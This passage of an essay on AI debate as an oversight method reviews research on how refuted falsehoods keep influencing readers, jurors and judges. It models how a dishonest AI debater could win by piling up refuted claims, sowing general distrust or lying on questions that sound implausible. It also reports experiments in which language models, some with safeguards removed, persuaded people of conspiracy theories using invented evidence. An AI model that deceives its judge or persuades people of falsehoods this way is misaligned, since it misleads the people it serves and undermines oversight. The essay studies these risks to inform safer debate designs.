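*Does explaining the origins of misinformation improve the effectiveness* (Connor Desai and Reimers, 2022) tested whether a correction works better when it explains why the false claim was made. The 365 participants read about the fire in a series of tweets. Some learned only that the claim was false, while others also learned that its source had lied or had made an honest mistake. All three corrections reduced participants' use of the claim, but there was no evidence that either explanation worked better than the plain correction. A second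 experiment with a different story gave the same result. This counts against the idea that readers only need to know where the falsehood came from, although they may have other reasons to doubt a correction.

### How much belief goes and how much stays

Meta-analyses, which combine the results of many experiments, measure both how far corrections reduce belief in a falsehood and how much the corrected falsehood still influences people compared with those who never heard it. The two measures are easy to confuse, and researchers often express both as *d*, the difference between two groups' averages divided by the typical spread of individual scores.

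Corrections reduce belief in falsehoods. In *How to unring the bell*, Walter and Murphy (2018) combined 65 results and found a moderate average effect (a correlation of .35, or a *d* of about 0.75). At that size, the average person who received a correction believes the falsehood less strongly than roughly 77% of people who did not. The correlation was .48 for falsehoods researchers had made up and .14 for real-world ones. The warehouse fire is invented, so experiments that use it probably overstate how well correction works on beliefs people already hold.

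Estimates of how much of a falsehood's effect remains after correction differ widely. *A meta-analytic examination of the continued influence of misinformation* (Walter and Tukachinsky, 2019) combined 32 studies with 6,527 participants and found that corrections do not entirely eliminate the effect. The remaining effect was small, a correlation of .05 or a *d* of about 0.1, and only just statistically significant. A 2017 meta-analysis had put it between 0.75 and 1.06, at least seven times as large. In that analysis the falsehoods themselves had an effect of 2.41 to 3.08, so about a third of their influence survived correction, though this fraction is rough because the averages come partly from different experiments.

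The two answers were confused in a dispute about scientific misinformation. *A meta-analysis of correction effects in science-relevant misinformation* (Chan and Albarracín, 2023) analyzed 205 effect sizes and concluded that attempts to debunk false scientific claims "were, on average, not successful". The average effect was *d* = 0.19, with a margin of error that included zero. Butler, DeGutis and colleagues (2025) objected in *Corrections are effective for science misinformation* that this average mixed two different quantities.

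The average counted the reduction in belief as positive and the influence that remained as negative. If a correction removes half of a falsehood's influence, the two halves cancel and the average is zero, even though the correction did a lot of good. In *Reply to: Corrections are effective for science misinformation* (2025), Chan and Albarracín describe the measure the same way but defend it because only 28% of the experiments measured both quantities, and combining them let the researchers use all the data. Taken alone, the reduction in belief had a *d* of 0.39, with a margin of error from 0.28 to 0.50. Both sides therefore accept that corrections of scientific falsehoods work to some extent.

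Chan and Albarracín also found signs of selective publication in opposite directions. Researchers who study corrections may leave failed corrections unpublished, while those who study persistence may leave out experiments in which little persisted. If so, the published literature exaggerates both how well corrections work and how much of a falsehood remains after them.

Experiments do not always find that a falsehood keeps its influence after correction. *Did he or didn't he?* tested whether retracted accusations still affect people's impressions of a person, and its three experiments produced mixed results. The combined data gave no conclusive evidence of continued influence on how likeable the person seemed or on inferences about them, though the estimate for inferences was compatible with a moderate effect.

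The American Psychological Association's *Using Psychological Science to Understand and Fight Health Misinformation* takes the middle position that debunking generally reduces misperceptions without eliminating them. The evidence supports this general pattern well, but it doesn't settle how much misperception remains. Estimates differ several-fold, and anyone applying the finding to debate has to choose among them.

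### The backfire effect

For some years researchers worried about a backfire effect, in which correcting a falsehood strengthens people's belief in it. In one version, the correction makes the falsehood more familiar by repeating it. People are more likely to believe familiar statements, so someone who later forgets the correction could believe the falsehood more than before.

A much-cited experiment by Skurnik and colleagues seemed to show that correcting myths can backfire. Thirty minutes after reading a list of myths and facts about vaccines, people had less favourable attitudes to vaccination than a comparison group. In *Correction format has a limited role when debunking misinformation*, Swire-Thompson, Cook and colleagues (2021) note that the experiment is hard to evaluate because Skurnik and colleagues never published it, and that recent research has not consistently found the effect.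 One of those later experiments followed younger and older adults for three weeks and found that no correction left people believing a myth more than they had at the start.

In another version, associated with the political scientists Brendan Nyhan and Jason Reifler, people defend their political views against a correction and end up believing the falsehood more firmly. Most later attempts also failed to reproduce this as a general pattern. Political corrections have a weak effect, with an average correlation of .15 in Walter and Murphy's meta-analysis, but on average they make people's beliefs more accurate.

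An honest debater who quotes a false claim to refute it is therefore unlikely to help the opponent. Repeating the claim may even be useful. In Wong and colleagues' experiment, the average score fell from 0.55 to 0.49 when the correction first restated what the earlier report had said. Students recalling the story also mentioned the change of cause 53% of the time, compared with 32% without the restatement.

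### Wording, discussion and individual differences

Even if repeating a falsehood is harmless, it might still matter whether a correction starts with the myth or the fact. Swire-Thompson and colleagues compared corrections that opened with the myth, opened with the fact, or gave only the fact. In their first experiment, 588 Americans read misleading material about climate change and then one of the corrections. The three groups' overall scores on a five-point scale were nearly identical, at 3.54, 3.64 and 3.50.

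The formats did differ on one question. People given the myth-first format estimated that 77% of climate scientists agree that humans are causing global warming, while those given the other two formats estimated 89% and 88%. The correction had said 97%. Swire-Thompson and colleagues warned that this result might be unreliable because it came from a single question. After four experiments, they concluded that the format of a correction matters little as long as the correction contains the essential information.

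The amount of explanation seems to matter more. *Effective mitigation of the belief perseverance bias after the retraction of misinformation* reviews earlier work and reports that refutations explaining why a claim is wrong work better than statements that merely withdraw it, and that longer refutations seem to work better than one-sentence ones. In the 2017 meta-analysis, however, more detailed corrections went with a larger fall in belief but also with more remaining influence from the falsehood, possibly because researchers wrote the longest corrections for the most persuasive falsehoods. The correlation alone cannot show that.

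*Explicit warnings reduce but do not eliminate the continued influence of misinformation* (2010) reports that participants relied less on a withdrawn claim if researchers had described the continued influence effect to them beforehand, but still relied on it to some extent. The effect can occur even in people who remember the correction well, so a rule that only requires a judge to remember the refutation may not prevent it.

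Discussion had a larger effect in a small experiment. Chen, Zhong and Li (2024), in *The inhibitory impact of collaboration on the continued influence effect of misinformation*, had 48 students read corrected and uncorrected news stories. Some then recalled the stories alone and others in discussion with two other people. Everyone then answered questions individually. On corrected stories, the students who had discussed them scored 0.57 for reliance on the false claim, compared with 0.71 for those who had worked alone. The students who had discussed the stories also remembered the corrections better.

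Students who had talked also scored lower on uncorrected stories (0.70 against 0.78), so only part of the difference is specific to correction. Chen and colleagues also analysed the 48 students as separate individuals, although group members had heard the same conversation, which makes the evidence look stronger than it is. In a later experiment, taking turns reduced the effect more reliably than free conversation. Debaters also take turns, but these students were trying to help one another remember, and nobody gained from maintaining the false claim.

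People also differ in how well they respond to corrections. Hutmacher, Appel and colleagues (2024), in *Fluid intelligence but not need for cognition is associated with attitude change*, gave participants an article that described an Estonian experiment with flexible working hours as a failure, then a correction. People who did better on a test of logical reasoning changed their attitudes more after the correction. How much they said they enjoyed hard thinking made no significant difference, and a second study had the same results. Choosing debate judges for their reasoning ability may therefore help more than choosing them for their enjoyment of hard thinking.

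Wong and colleagues found a similar pattern for reading, with corrections making a bigger difference to students who did well on a test of vocabulary and comprehension. Working memory, the capacity to hold and process information over a short time, did not predict how much students relied on the false claim, but this is weak evidence because the study's measures of working memory were unreliable.

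They also recorded the students' eye movements to see how readers handle corrections. Students spent longer on passages that contained a correction, even after allowing for length, and less time on surrounding details irrelevant to the cause. So they noticed the correction and appear to have thought about it. But reading time alone did not predict how much they later relied on the falsehood. Slower reading went with less reliance when the correction left out the original claim and with more reliance when it restated the claim, a pattern that Wong and colleagues call tentative. A judge who reads a correction slowly and attentively may therefore still rely on the falsehood.

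### A judge instead of a reader

The participants in these experiments usually read a short correction and then answered questions about a story that did not matter to them. Nobody defended the false claim after it was corrected, and the participants did not have to declare a winner. Some of the differences between their position and a debate judge's favour the honest debater.

The honest debater can explain at length why a claim is false. Under precommitment, the honest debater also already has an alternative answer, so refuting the liar's answer need not leave a gap in the judge's account of the case. A judge who reads a written debate can reread the refutation before deciding. That should help if the problem is retrieving the refutation from memory, but not if the judge never integrated it into their understanding of the case.

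Having to reach a verdict might also help, since it gives the judge a reason to sort the surviving claims from the refuted ones. The experiments give little evidence either way. Participants in the fire experiments did not have to reach one, and Hutmacher and colleagues' result suggests that willingness to think hard is not enough.

Other differences between the experiments and debate favour the liar. The correction in the fire report comes from a police investigator with no stake in the matter, whereas a debate judge has reason to discount a correction from an opponent who wants to win. Hey and colleagues found that corrections from a less credible source left more of the falsehood's influence in place. Walter and Tukachinsky found that corrections work best when they come from the source of the falsehood, which in a debate would require the liar to concede.

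They also found that corrections work less well when people have heard the falsehood several times, or when time passes between the falsehood and the correction. A dishonest debater can repeat a claim before the opponent's turn and defend it afterwards. Letting the opponent reply early would limit the repetition, but Johnson and Seifert's result suggests that a quick reply doesn't by itself stop the falsehood from influencing people.

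Timing may matter for evidence as well. If a dishonest debater quotes a website and the honest debater shows a turn later that the website is unreliable, the judge may already have built the quotation into their view of the case. In Hey and colleagues' experiment, information about a source made no difference when it arrived late. An honest debater might do better, because they would argue the point instead of merely naming the source. Still, rules that make debaters describe a source before quoting it would be safer.

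### Ten refuted claims

The small influence that one false claim keeps after correction will rarely decide a debate, but the influence of many such claims adds up. Suppose a judge gives the honest debater's evidence a weight of 1.0 and each of the liar's ten false claims a weight of 0.5. Before any refutation, the false claims outweigh the evidence by 5.0 to 1.0.

The honest debater then refutes all ten claims. If each claim keeps a fifth of its weight, it still counts for 0.1, and the ten together count for 1.0. The judge is now undecided, and an eleventh refuted claim would give the liar the win. Unlike a Gish gallop, this tactic works even when the honest debater has time to answer every claim.

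The result depends heavily on the fraction that survives:

| Share of a claim's weight that survives refutation | Weight left per claim | Refuted claims needed to cancel evidence worth 1.0 |
|---|---|---|
| One twentieth | 0.025 | 40 |
| One tenth | 0.05 | 20 |
| One fifth | 0.1 | 10 |
| One third | 0.17 | 6 |
| One half | 0.25 | 4 |

In the 2017 meta-analysis, roughly a third of a falsehood's effect remained after correction. Walter and Tukachinsky found that much less remained, which suggests a value nearer the top of the table. But neither meta-analysis measured how much weight a judge gives a corrected falsehood. The stories in these experiments also typically contain one falsehood each, so they don't show whether the remaining effects of ten falsehoods would simply add together.

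A judge who has watched one debater lose ten exchanges may stop trusting that debater. If each exposed falsehood lowers the liar's credibility by 0.15 but keeps 0.1 of its influence on the judge, the liar loses a net 0.05 per refuted claim, or 0.5 after ten, which favours the honest side.

The experiments do not show that readers impose this penalty unprompted. In an earlier study that Connor Desai and Reimers describe, readers thought worse of an author who had lied than of one who had made a mistake, but the false story influenced their beliefs equally either way. Neither that study nor Connor Desai and Reimers' own experiments tested the question that matters here, whether readers would distrust the liar's other claims.

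The rules of a debate can supply the penalty instead. Under the one-flaw rule, a single exposed falsehood loses the debate, so a liar gains nothing from what remains of ten corrected ones. The judge still has to apply the rule while half-believing some of what they heard, as jurors must when a court tells them to disregard evidence. A limit on the number of claims is easier to enforce. With five claims instead of ten, the leftover in the example is 0.5 and the honest side wins comfortably.

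Recursion, which narrows a debate to one disputed sub-claim, could help further if a new judge decided that sub-claim without reading the earlier rounds. Claims the new judge had never seen could not influence the decision. Requiring the original judge to list the claims that support the verdict would also make it harder to rely on a refuted claim without noticing. However, a new judge may lack context that the decision needs, and the original judge can decide on other grounds and then write a plausible list.

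None of the experiments described here asked participants to judge between two debaters, so they cannot show how much a refuted claim would still affect the verdict. A test of this could easily use the same three groups as the warehouse fire experiments. One group of judges would read debates without a particular false claim, a second would read the same debates with the claim unanswered, and a third would read them with the claim refuted. If the honest side won 90% of the debates without the claim and 85% of those in which it refuted the claim, the remaining effect would be five percentage points. Repeating the test with one, five and ten refuted claims would show whether these effects add up.

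## Public discussions of science and jury trials: refutation when both sides are heard

Participants in the warehouse fire experiments read a correction that nobody disputed. In a public discussion or a trial, someone tries to convince an audience of a false claim, and an opponent attacks the claim in front of the same audience. These settings are closer to AI debate, and psychologists have run experiments on both.

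These experiments can support the central claim only if they show that attacks on false claims succeed more often than attacks on true ones. A dishonest debater will also attack the honest debater's case, and if both attacks work equally well, training gives debaters no incentive to argue for the truth.

### Replying to a science denier

In 2019 the psychologists Philipp Schmid and Cornelia Betsch published six online experiments on how an advocate for science can answer someone who rejects well-established findings. The 1,773 participants heard or read a discussion in which a speaker argued against vaccination or, in one experiment, against action on climate change. The vaccine was for an invented disease, dysomeria. Participants rated their attitude toward getting vaccinated or acting on climate change, and their intention to do so, both before and after the discussion.

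Some participants heard only the denier. The others also heard an advocate, who used a topic rebuttal, a technique rebuttal, or both. A topic rebuttal corrects the facts. When the denier complained that the vaccine was not 100% safe, the advocate replied that official laboratories screened every batch. A technique rebuttal exposes the denier's rhetorical trick. The advocate called the demand for complete safety an "impossible expectation" because no medical product, not even aspirin, can meet it.

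The results below are in *g*, a version of *d* that corrects for small samples. Positive numbers mean a shift towards the scientific position.

| Comparison | Attitude | Intention |
|---|---|---|
| After the discussion, compared with before | −0.32 | −0.21 |
| An advocate replied, compared with no reply | 0.49 | 0.57 |
| Topic rebuttal, compared with no topic rebuttal | 0.21 | 0.33 |
| Technique rebuttal, compared with no technique rebuttal | 0.31 | 0.31 |

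Both kinds of rebuttal worked. Using them together had no detectable benefit over using one, and in the largest experiment the difference was close to zero. The first experiment had 112 German students, and later ones repeated it with more varied participants and in the United States. The climate experiment was a partial exception because the denier changed people's attitudes but had no clear effect on their intentions.

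An advocate's rebuttal reduced the damage, but in five of the six experiments the discussion usually still left people less favourable to the scientific position than before. Schmid and Betsch advise advocates to take part unless refusing would get the discussion cancelled, in which case they think refusing is better.

After a loss of this kind, an honest debater still wins if the judge's confidence in the true answer stays above 50%, as when it falls from 80% to 70%. A fall from 55% to 45% would reverse the verdict. Debate is meant for questions on which the judge may have little to go on, so the judge's confidence may start close to 50%.

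Rebuttal helped most among the people the denier had influenced most. When nobody replied, the denier did about 14 points more damage, on a 100-point scale, among people with little confidence in vaccines than among people with a lot. Compared with no reply, correcting the facts raised intention to get vaccinated by 15 points in the first group and 7 in the second. Among Americans, conservatives gained 15 points and liberals 6. These comparisons were exploratory, and the political difference did not appear in the German samples. People who had lost more also had more to regain, which may explain part of the pattern.

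Schmid and Betsch's sample script also bears on Brandolini's law. The denier speaks for about 110 words. The reply with both rebuttals takes about 165, one and a half times as many, and the part that exposes the technique takes only about 55. Such replies need not take long to prepare either. Schmid and Betsch found that most arguments against vaccination fall under five topics and use five techniques, so an advocate who sticks to one kind of rebuttal can prepare five messages and reuse them. But the researchers wrote both speeches, and the vaccine was invented, so nobody had to check any facts about it. An AI debater may have no stock reply to a new research question.

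The experiments also test only half of what the central claim requires, because the advocate was always right. A dishonest debater can falsely accuse an honest one of setting an impossible expectation, and these results don't show that the accusation would fail. Schmid and Betsch tested several explanations for why rebuttal worked, including that it made the denier's arguments seem weaker, but none accounted for the effect. People may have responded to the truth of the reply, or only to hearing someone disagree.

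### When attacks work on good and bad science alike

Experiments on expert witnesses can separate these possibilities, because researchers can vary whether the criticism of an expert is justified. Jurors depend on experts, as a debate judge depends on debaters, because they don't know the subject. In *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), the US Supreme Court made trial judges responsible for keeping unreliable science out of court. It also expected cross-examination, opposing evidence and instructions on the burden of proof to limit the harm from any that was admitted. That expectation is close to the central claim.

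Lora Levett and Margaret Kovera tested one of these safeguards, the opposing expert. Their mock jurors read the transcript of a child sexual abuse trial in which a defence expert testified about how suggestible witnesses are. The quality of the research behind this testimony varied. Some jurors read no opposing testimony, some read testimony from a standard opposing expert for the prosecution, and some read testimony from an opposing expert who discussed the methods of the defence expert's research.

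Jurors who read an opposing expert returned more guilty verdicts whether the defence expert's research was sound or flawed, and whether or not the opponent discussed its methods. If the opposing expert had helped jurors recognise bad science, the defence expert should have lost influence mainly when the research was flawed. There was one sign that jurors distinguished flawed research from sound research. They rated the defence expert as less credible when the opponent pointed out that the research lacked a control group, but this result was only marginally significant.

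According to *Making Science Clear in Court*, Kovera's review from the Association for Psychological Science, the opposing expert led jurors to question whether scientists generally accepted the research, and then to doubt both experts. In *Evaluating and improving the opposing expert safeguard against junk science*, Levett (2005) found the same general distrust in a mock murder trial. She also tried several improvements to the safeguard and concluded that they needed more research.

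Psychologists distinguish between sensitivity, the useful outcome, in which jurors tell good testimony from bad, and scepticism, in which they believe all of it less. Research on experts who explain how eyewitnesses make mistakes also uses this distinction. *An Examination of the Causes and Solutions to Eyewitness Error* describes a summary of 12 experiments from before 1995. Expert testimony made jurors more sceptical of eyewitnesses in 10 of the experiments, and it increased sensitivity in two of the eight that could measure it.

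A study that measures only whether an attack on testimony succeeds may not show whether jurors became more discerning or merely more distrustful. In another mock trial, 155 participants heard invalid testimony about hair comparison, and an opposing expert led to more verdicts of not guilty. That was the right effect, but no group heard valid testimony, so we cannot tell which of the two changes caused it.

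General scepticism can make an honest debater lose. Suppose a judge starts out favouring the wrong answer by 2 points. The honest case is worth 6 points and the dishonest case 3, so the honest side wins by 1. If refutation makes the judge more sensitive to the difference between true and false claims, and cuts the dishonest case to 1 point, the honest side wins by 3. If it makes the judge distrust both sides equally and halves both cases, the honest case is worth 3 points and the dishonest case 1.5. That 1.5-point margin is smaller than the judge's initial 2-point preference, so the wrong answer wins by half a point.

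If a dishonest debater's answer sounds right at first, the debater may therefore be able to win just by persuading the judge that neither side is reliable. Litigants have used a similar tactic. *A scientist's take on scientific evidence in the courtroom* (2023) describes expert testimony that parties sometimes offer to create uncertainty.

### What helps jurors tell the difference

Some forms of refutation did make jurors more discerning. According to the Association for Psychological Science, an opposing expert helped when a visual demonstration showed jurors the study's flaws and how they undermined its conclusions. Scientifically informed cross-examination helped jurors notice a missing control group. It did not help them notice that a study had measured the wrong thing or that a psychological test gave unreliable scores.

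In *Individual versus group decision making*, Salerno, Bottoms and Peter-Hagene (2017) staged a mock trial in which one side's expert relied on strong research and the other's on weak research. All participants heard lawyers question the experts about matters such as their credentials. Half also heard questions that exposed flaws in the weak expert's research, and they more often reached the verdict that the strong research supported. People who enjoyed hard thinking also did better, although this trait made no significant difference in Hutmacher and colleagues' correction experiment. But the questions exposed flaws only in the weak research, so the mock trial does not show whether a misleading attack on the strong research would also have worked.

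When jurors deliberated in groups, however, juries were more likely to reach the accurate verdict if the jurors who already favoured it talked more about matters such as credentials, relative to the research. Salerno and colleagues think that these arguments won over people whom the science had not convinced. This helps when the people making the arguments are right, but someone on the wrong side can talk about credentials just as easily. *The Message or the Messenger* (2025) lists prestigious degrees among the things that bias people towards some experts. AI debate removes this part of the problem if the debaters are copies of one model, since neither has a more prestigious degree.

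Part of the failure in court may come from the lawyers who question the experts. Kovera and her colleagues showed lawyers several versions of a planned expert's research, some sound and some badly flawed. 95% of the lawyers said they would ask the court to exclude the research, and its quality made no difference. They also challenged the soundness of the good study as often as that of the bad ones. A capable AI debater should be better at finding the real flaw, but the judge would still have to tell its criticism from an equally fluent attack on sound work.

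I think Levett and Kovera's result is the most direct human evidence against the central claim, because the attack worked about equally well on sound and unsound research. It isn't conclusive, though, since jurors reading a transcript cannot make the experts keep arguing until the dispute comes down to something the jurors can check themselves. The judge caught Alice's false count of primes that way, and the successful demonstration did something similar by taking jurors through the error one step at a time.

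### Telling jurors to ignore evidence

Jurors sometimes hear evidence that the rules do not allow, such as a witness's remark about the defendant's criminal record, and the judge usually tells them to disregard it. Steblay, Hosch and colleagues (2006), in *The Impact on Juror Verdicts of Judicial Instruction to Disregard Inadmissible Evidence*, combined 175 tests from 48 studies with 8,474 participants. Inadmissible evidence shifted verdicts toward the side it favored, and the instruction did not eliminate this effect. Temple Law School's *Pay No Attention to the Man Behind the Curtain* quotes their description of the remaining effect as small but "quite robust".

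An instruction to ignore evidence can even draw attention to it. In the University of Chicago's jury project in the 1950s, some mock jurors learned that the defendant had insurance. Jurors whom the judge told to ignore this awarded more money than those who heard it when no one objected. This may be because people resist being told what not to consider, or because trying to suppress a thought while following a complicated case brings it to mind more often.

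These results resemble the continued influence effect, but inadmissible evidence is often true. A warrantless wiretap may record a real confession, and a juror who can't forget it is not making a factual mistake. The reason for excluding evidence therefore matters. In one experiment, fewer mock jurors convicted when told that a wiretap was unreliable than when told that the police had obtained it illegally. Steblay and colleagues likewise found that jurors may comply more when the judge gives a reason.

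An honest debater who shows that a claim is false gives the judge that kind of reason, so the studies of inadmissible evidence probably overstate how much influence a refuted claim would keep. Those studies apply more directly to the one-flaw rule, under which a judge may have to ignore a persuasive claim that nobody has refuted, much as a juror has to ignore the illegal wiretap.

Sandberg, Neal and O'Hara (2024), in *Can Jurors Disregard Inadmissible Evidence?*, looked for a better instruction. Their participants read about a man who had shot someone in a bar fight and claimed self-defence, and they learned of an old conviction that the law did not allow them to consider. The researchers tried four additions to the trial:

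- The defence lawyer questioned why the prosecution had mentioned the conviction.
- The judge explained why the conviction was inadmissible.
- Jurors promised at the start to disregard inadmissible evidence.
- Jurors gave advice to future jurors on how to disregard it.

In the first study, with 322 participants, only the combination of all four additions had a significant effect. The estimated chance of a not-guilty vote was 60% with all four and 48% with none.

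The second study, with 624 participants, makes this less convincing. Hearing about the old conviction had no significant effect on verdicts, so the additions had little influence to remove. The full package led to fewer convictions than the standard instruction, but the reduction was significant only on a one-tailed test, which checks for an effect only in the predicted direction. Jurors who received the package also convicted slightly less often than jurors who had never heard about the old conviction. That difference could be chance, or the package could have made people more lenient in general.

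Some jurors do not take in the instruction. *The impact of misinformation presented during jury deliberation on juror memory* (2024) reports an experiment in which a judge warned mock jurors about misinformation. The warning changed neither their memory errors nor their decisions. Only 6.5% mentioned it when they summarised the judge's instructions, and 25% did not remember receiving it. People who run AI debates can at least train their judges and test whether they understand the rules, which is harder to do with a new jury for every trial.

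### Rules of evidence

Trials rely partly on jurors' ability to ignore some of what they hear, but several rules also restrict what a party can say or change the consequences of saying it. The 2018 debate proposal has counterparts to some of these rules.

| Trial rule | How it limits cheap falsehoods | Counterpart in AI debate |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | The other side sees evidence before the trial and has time to check it | Precommitment reveals the answer but not the evidence |
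| Relevance | The court excludes material that does not bear on the dispute | Debaters should follow one line of argument, but nobody blocks a digression |
| Admissibility | A judge can keep misleading or unreliable material from the jury | None in the basic game |
| Burden of proof | One side loses if the evidence is too weak | None, because the judge simply picks a winner |
| Cross-examination | A witness has to answer specific questions | Debaters can challenge each other, and a later protocol lets them question an earlier copy of the opponent |
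| Perjury | A witness who knowingly lies under oath risks punishment | A debater loses if the judge accepts that it lied |

Disclosure addresses Brandolini's law most directly, because it lets each side check claims before its time to answer them begins. In court, Williamson could have researched the ocean chart before the hearing at which he had to explain it. An AI debate could give each side its opponent's sources in advance and enough computing time to examine them. The honest side would still do more work than the liar, but it would not run out of turns.

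Under the US Federal Rules of Evidence, a court can exclude even relevant evidence if its value is substantially outweighed by the danger of misleading jurors, wasting time or needlessly repeating a point. A Gish gallop can do all three. In a debate, a mediator could similarly remove forbidden kinds of argument before the judge reads the transcript, which should work better than telling the judge to ignore them. Temple Law School describes a legal brief about police recordings in which a detective tells a suspect "I know that you were right there". The brief urged courts to cut such statements from the recordings, on the grounds that instructing jurors to ignore them would not work.

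The difficulty is choosing the mediator. When Kovera and a colleague asked judges whether they would admit an expert's study, the study's quality did not affect their decisions. If the mediator has to decide whether a subtle scientific argument is sound, debate has only passed its original problem to the mediator. A mediator could more safely handle faults that are easy to check, such as a quotation that does not match its source.

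A burden of proof is harder to copy. Criminal courts require proof beyond reasonable doubt because they would rather acquit a guilty person than convict an innocent one. Debate's designers have no similar reason to favour one debater, and they don't know in advance which one is honest. They could instead require whoever makes a claim to support it. This would make a Gish gallop harder to carry out, but a liar could then attack true claims that are hard to prove just by raising doubts about them.

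A witness whose lie fools the jury may still be charged with perjury when new evidence appears, but the debate proposal has no such penalty, since a debater's reward depends on the judge's verdict. Developers could create a similar threat by rechecking a sample of debates with much more time and penalising any debater that had won with a false claim. This only works for lies that someone can eventually detect.

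### Lawyers cannot choose the true side

Supporters of debate can reply that trials are a poor comparison because somebody usually has to argue for the wrong side. A defence lawyer cannot switch sides after reading the evidence. Experts may also favour the party that hires them, and Kovera, in *Expert Evidence*, describes research on this "adversarial allegiance" among clinical psychologists. Irving and colleagues instead let debaters choose their answers, and if both choose the truth, neither has to refute a lie.

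If debaters can choose which answer to defend, a small advantage for the truth could be enough to make them honest nearly all the time. Suppose two debaters who give the same true answer each have an even chance of winning, and a false answer beats the true one 40% of the time. A debater that switches to the false answer lowers its chance of winning from 50% to 40%, so one that plays well tells the truth. A lawyer with a 40% chance of winning has to argue the case anyway, so the same advantage in court would still leave many wrong verdicts.

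But being able to choose a side doesn't create that advantage. Many science deniers choose theirs, and litigants choose experts whose opinions will help them win. A debater trained to win chooses its answer for the same reason. If attacks on sound research are as effective as attacks on flawed research, as they were in Levett and Kovera's experiment, the debater has no incentive to choose the true answer.

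The truth must also have an advantage on each kind of question that the debaters can recognise. Suppose the true answer wins 70% of the time on nine-tenths of questions but only 40% on the remaining tenth, where it sounds implausible. It wins 67% of the time overall, but a debater that can recognise the questions in that tenth will do better by lying on them. General scepticism also does most harm on these questions, because a judge who distrusts both sides falls back on what sounded plausible at the start. Experiments that assign one debater to the wrong answer can still measure the truth's advantage, provided that they report it separately for questions on which the judge's first impression is wrong.

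## AI systems that debunk and AI systems that mislead

Brandolini's law describes people, who have limited time and knowledge. Williamson spent eight months disputing one magazine article, and Borel needed six hours to check 16 sentences. In seconds, an AI system can answer a claim with facts that most people would have to look up, or invent a false claim.

### Talking people out of conspiracy theories

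*Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024) provides the best-known evidence that AI can refute falsehoods. Participants described a conspiracy theory they believed and the evidence that had convinced them. GPT-4 Turbo then tried to change their minds over three rounds of conversation. A control group talked to the model about an unrelated topic.

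Average belief in the theory fell by about 20%, and the effect remained two months later. Even people with deeply entrenched beliefs showed it, and participants also became less inclined to believe theories they had not discussed. *Kako razbiti teorije zarote*, the Slovene version of an essay by the researchers, reports that the conversations lasted 8.4 minutes on average and that about a quarter of participants no longer believed the theory afterwards.

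People who think the 2001 attack on the World Trade Center was staged often point out that jet fuel does not burn hot enough to melt steel. In an example from the essay, the model agreed but added that, according to the American Institute of Steel Construction, burning jet fuel gets hot enough to cut steel's strength by more than half, which is enough to bring down such towers. Few people know this, so someone who heard the argument from a relative would probably have no answer.

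The psychologist Robbie Sutton pointed out in Science News' *Talking to a chatbot may weaken someone's belief in conspiracy theories* that most participants still believed the theory after the conversation. A 20% fall lowers a belief rating of 80 out of 100 to 64. A debate judge whose confidence in a wrong answer fell from 80 to 64 would still choose it.

The study's main finding looks sound, although *Science* published an expression of concern about it in 2026. According to Phelan's news release summarising the notice, *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article*, the public dataset contained stray rows from a coding error and the researchers had applied their screening criteria inconsistently. They told *Science* that a corrected analysis gave results of the same direction, statistical significance and substantive size, and the journal was still evaluating those results.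 The corrected data file, *Data from: Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, has 2,044 people in the main analyses and still gives a reduction of about 20%. The political scientist Brendan Nyhan told Retraction Watch that he and his students had reproduced the results in two independent experiments (*Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories*).

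The model could draw on existing debunkings, an advantage that an AI debater may lack. David Rand, one of the researchers, says in New Atlas' *Purpose-built chatbot debunks conspiracy theories* that there is a lot of debunking information about classic conspiracy theories, and that the model is good at pulling it together. People had already done much of the slow work of refuting these theories, and the model found the relevant part and fitted it to what each participant had said.

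*Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (Costello, Rabb and colleagues, 2026) tested a harder case, in which little was yet known about the events. It studied beliefs about the attempt to assassinate Donald Trump in July 2024 and the killing of the activist Charlie Kirk in September 2025. According to New Atlas, the two experiments had 1,514 participants, and the chatbot said so when there was too little information to draw a conclusion. An earlier version of the paper reports that, among the 789 people in the Trump experiment, those who talked with the AI about their theory believed it less than those who read a fact sheet or chatted about something else (*d* = 0.38). So the AI could help before anyone had compiled rebuttals, although it still depended on what others had found out about the shootings.

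### Why the conversations work

The conversations might work because of the facts, or because the AI is polite, patient or apparently neutral. *Just the Facts*, first released in 2025, tested these explanations by dividing 1,297 people among eight versions of the conversation. In the paper's 2026 version, only telling the AI to persuade without evidence or reasoned counterargument clearly weakened the effect. Belief still fell by 11.6 points on a 100-point scale when the AI supplied facts and counterarguments but was not told to persuade.

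Whether people know they are talking to a machine seems to matter little. *Dialogues with Large Language Models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, an experiment with 955 people, found that the conversations also reduced these beliefs when participants thought the AI was a human.

*Just the Facts* also tested an AI instructed to be as brief as it could while still persuading. Its replies were roughly half as long but not detectably less persuasive. An honest debater may therefore be able to refute a claim within a strict word limit, if the limit leaves room for the facts.

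A debate judge also knows that both sides are trying to win, which could make the judge discount everything they hear. Evidence on whether knowing about persuasive intent has this effect is mixed. In *Just the Facts*, belief fell by 9.1 points even when participants knew the AI would try to persuade them, a drop not detectably smaller than in the standard version. But in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026), which covered 60 policy issues, disclosing the AI's intent to persuade cut the average change in attitude from about 13 points to 6.3. Telling people only that they were talking to an AI had no such effect.

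The difference may come from the topics, since facts can settle whether jet fuel weakens steel but can't settle on their own whether a policy is a good idea. Warnings would help an honest debater if they made opinions less persuasive without weakening good evidence as much. Neither result shows that they do, because neither compares how a warning affects true and false factual arguments.

### Talking people into conspiracy theories

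All these chatbots argued against conspiracy theories, so their success could have come from being right or just from having a lot to say. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) separated these explanations in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* by making models argue in both directions. In four experiments, 3,996 Americans each named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, and a model tried to convince them either that it was true or that it was false. An automated fact-check rated about nine in ten of these theories as false.

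The first three experiments used GPT-4o. The first used a version with nearly all its safeguards removed. In the third, the researchers told the model to use only accurate and truthful arguments. In the fourth, they used newer models and allowed them to invent evidence.

| Model | Rise in belief when it argued for the theory | Fall in belief when it argued against the theory | False share of its claims when arguing for the theory |
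|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o without safeguards | 13.6 points | 12.1 points | 26.5% |
| Standard GPT-4o | 11.9 | 12.9 | 22.8% |
| GPT-4o told to be accurate | 4.6 | 11.0 | 5.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 23.2 | 17.1 | 40.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 16.1 | 25.3 | 88.6% |
| Grok 4 | 20.9 | 18.5 | 82.1% |

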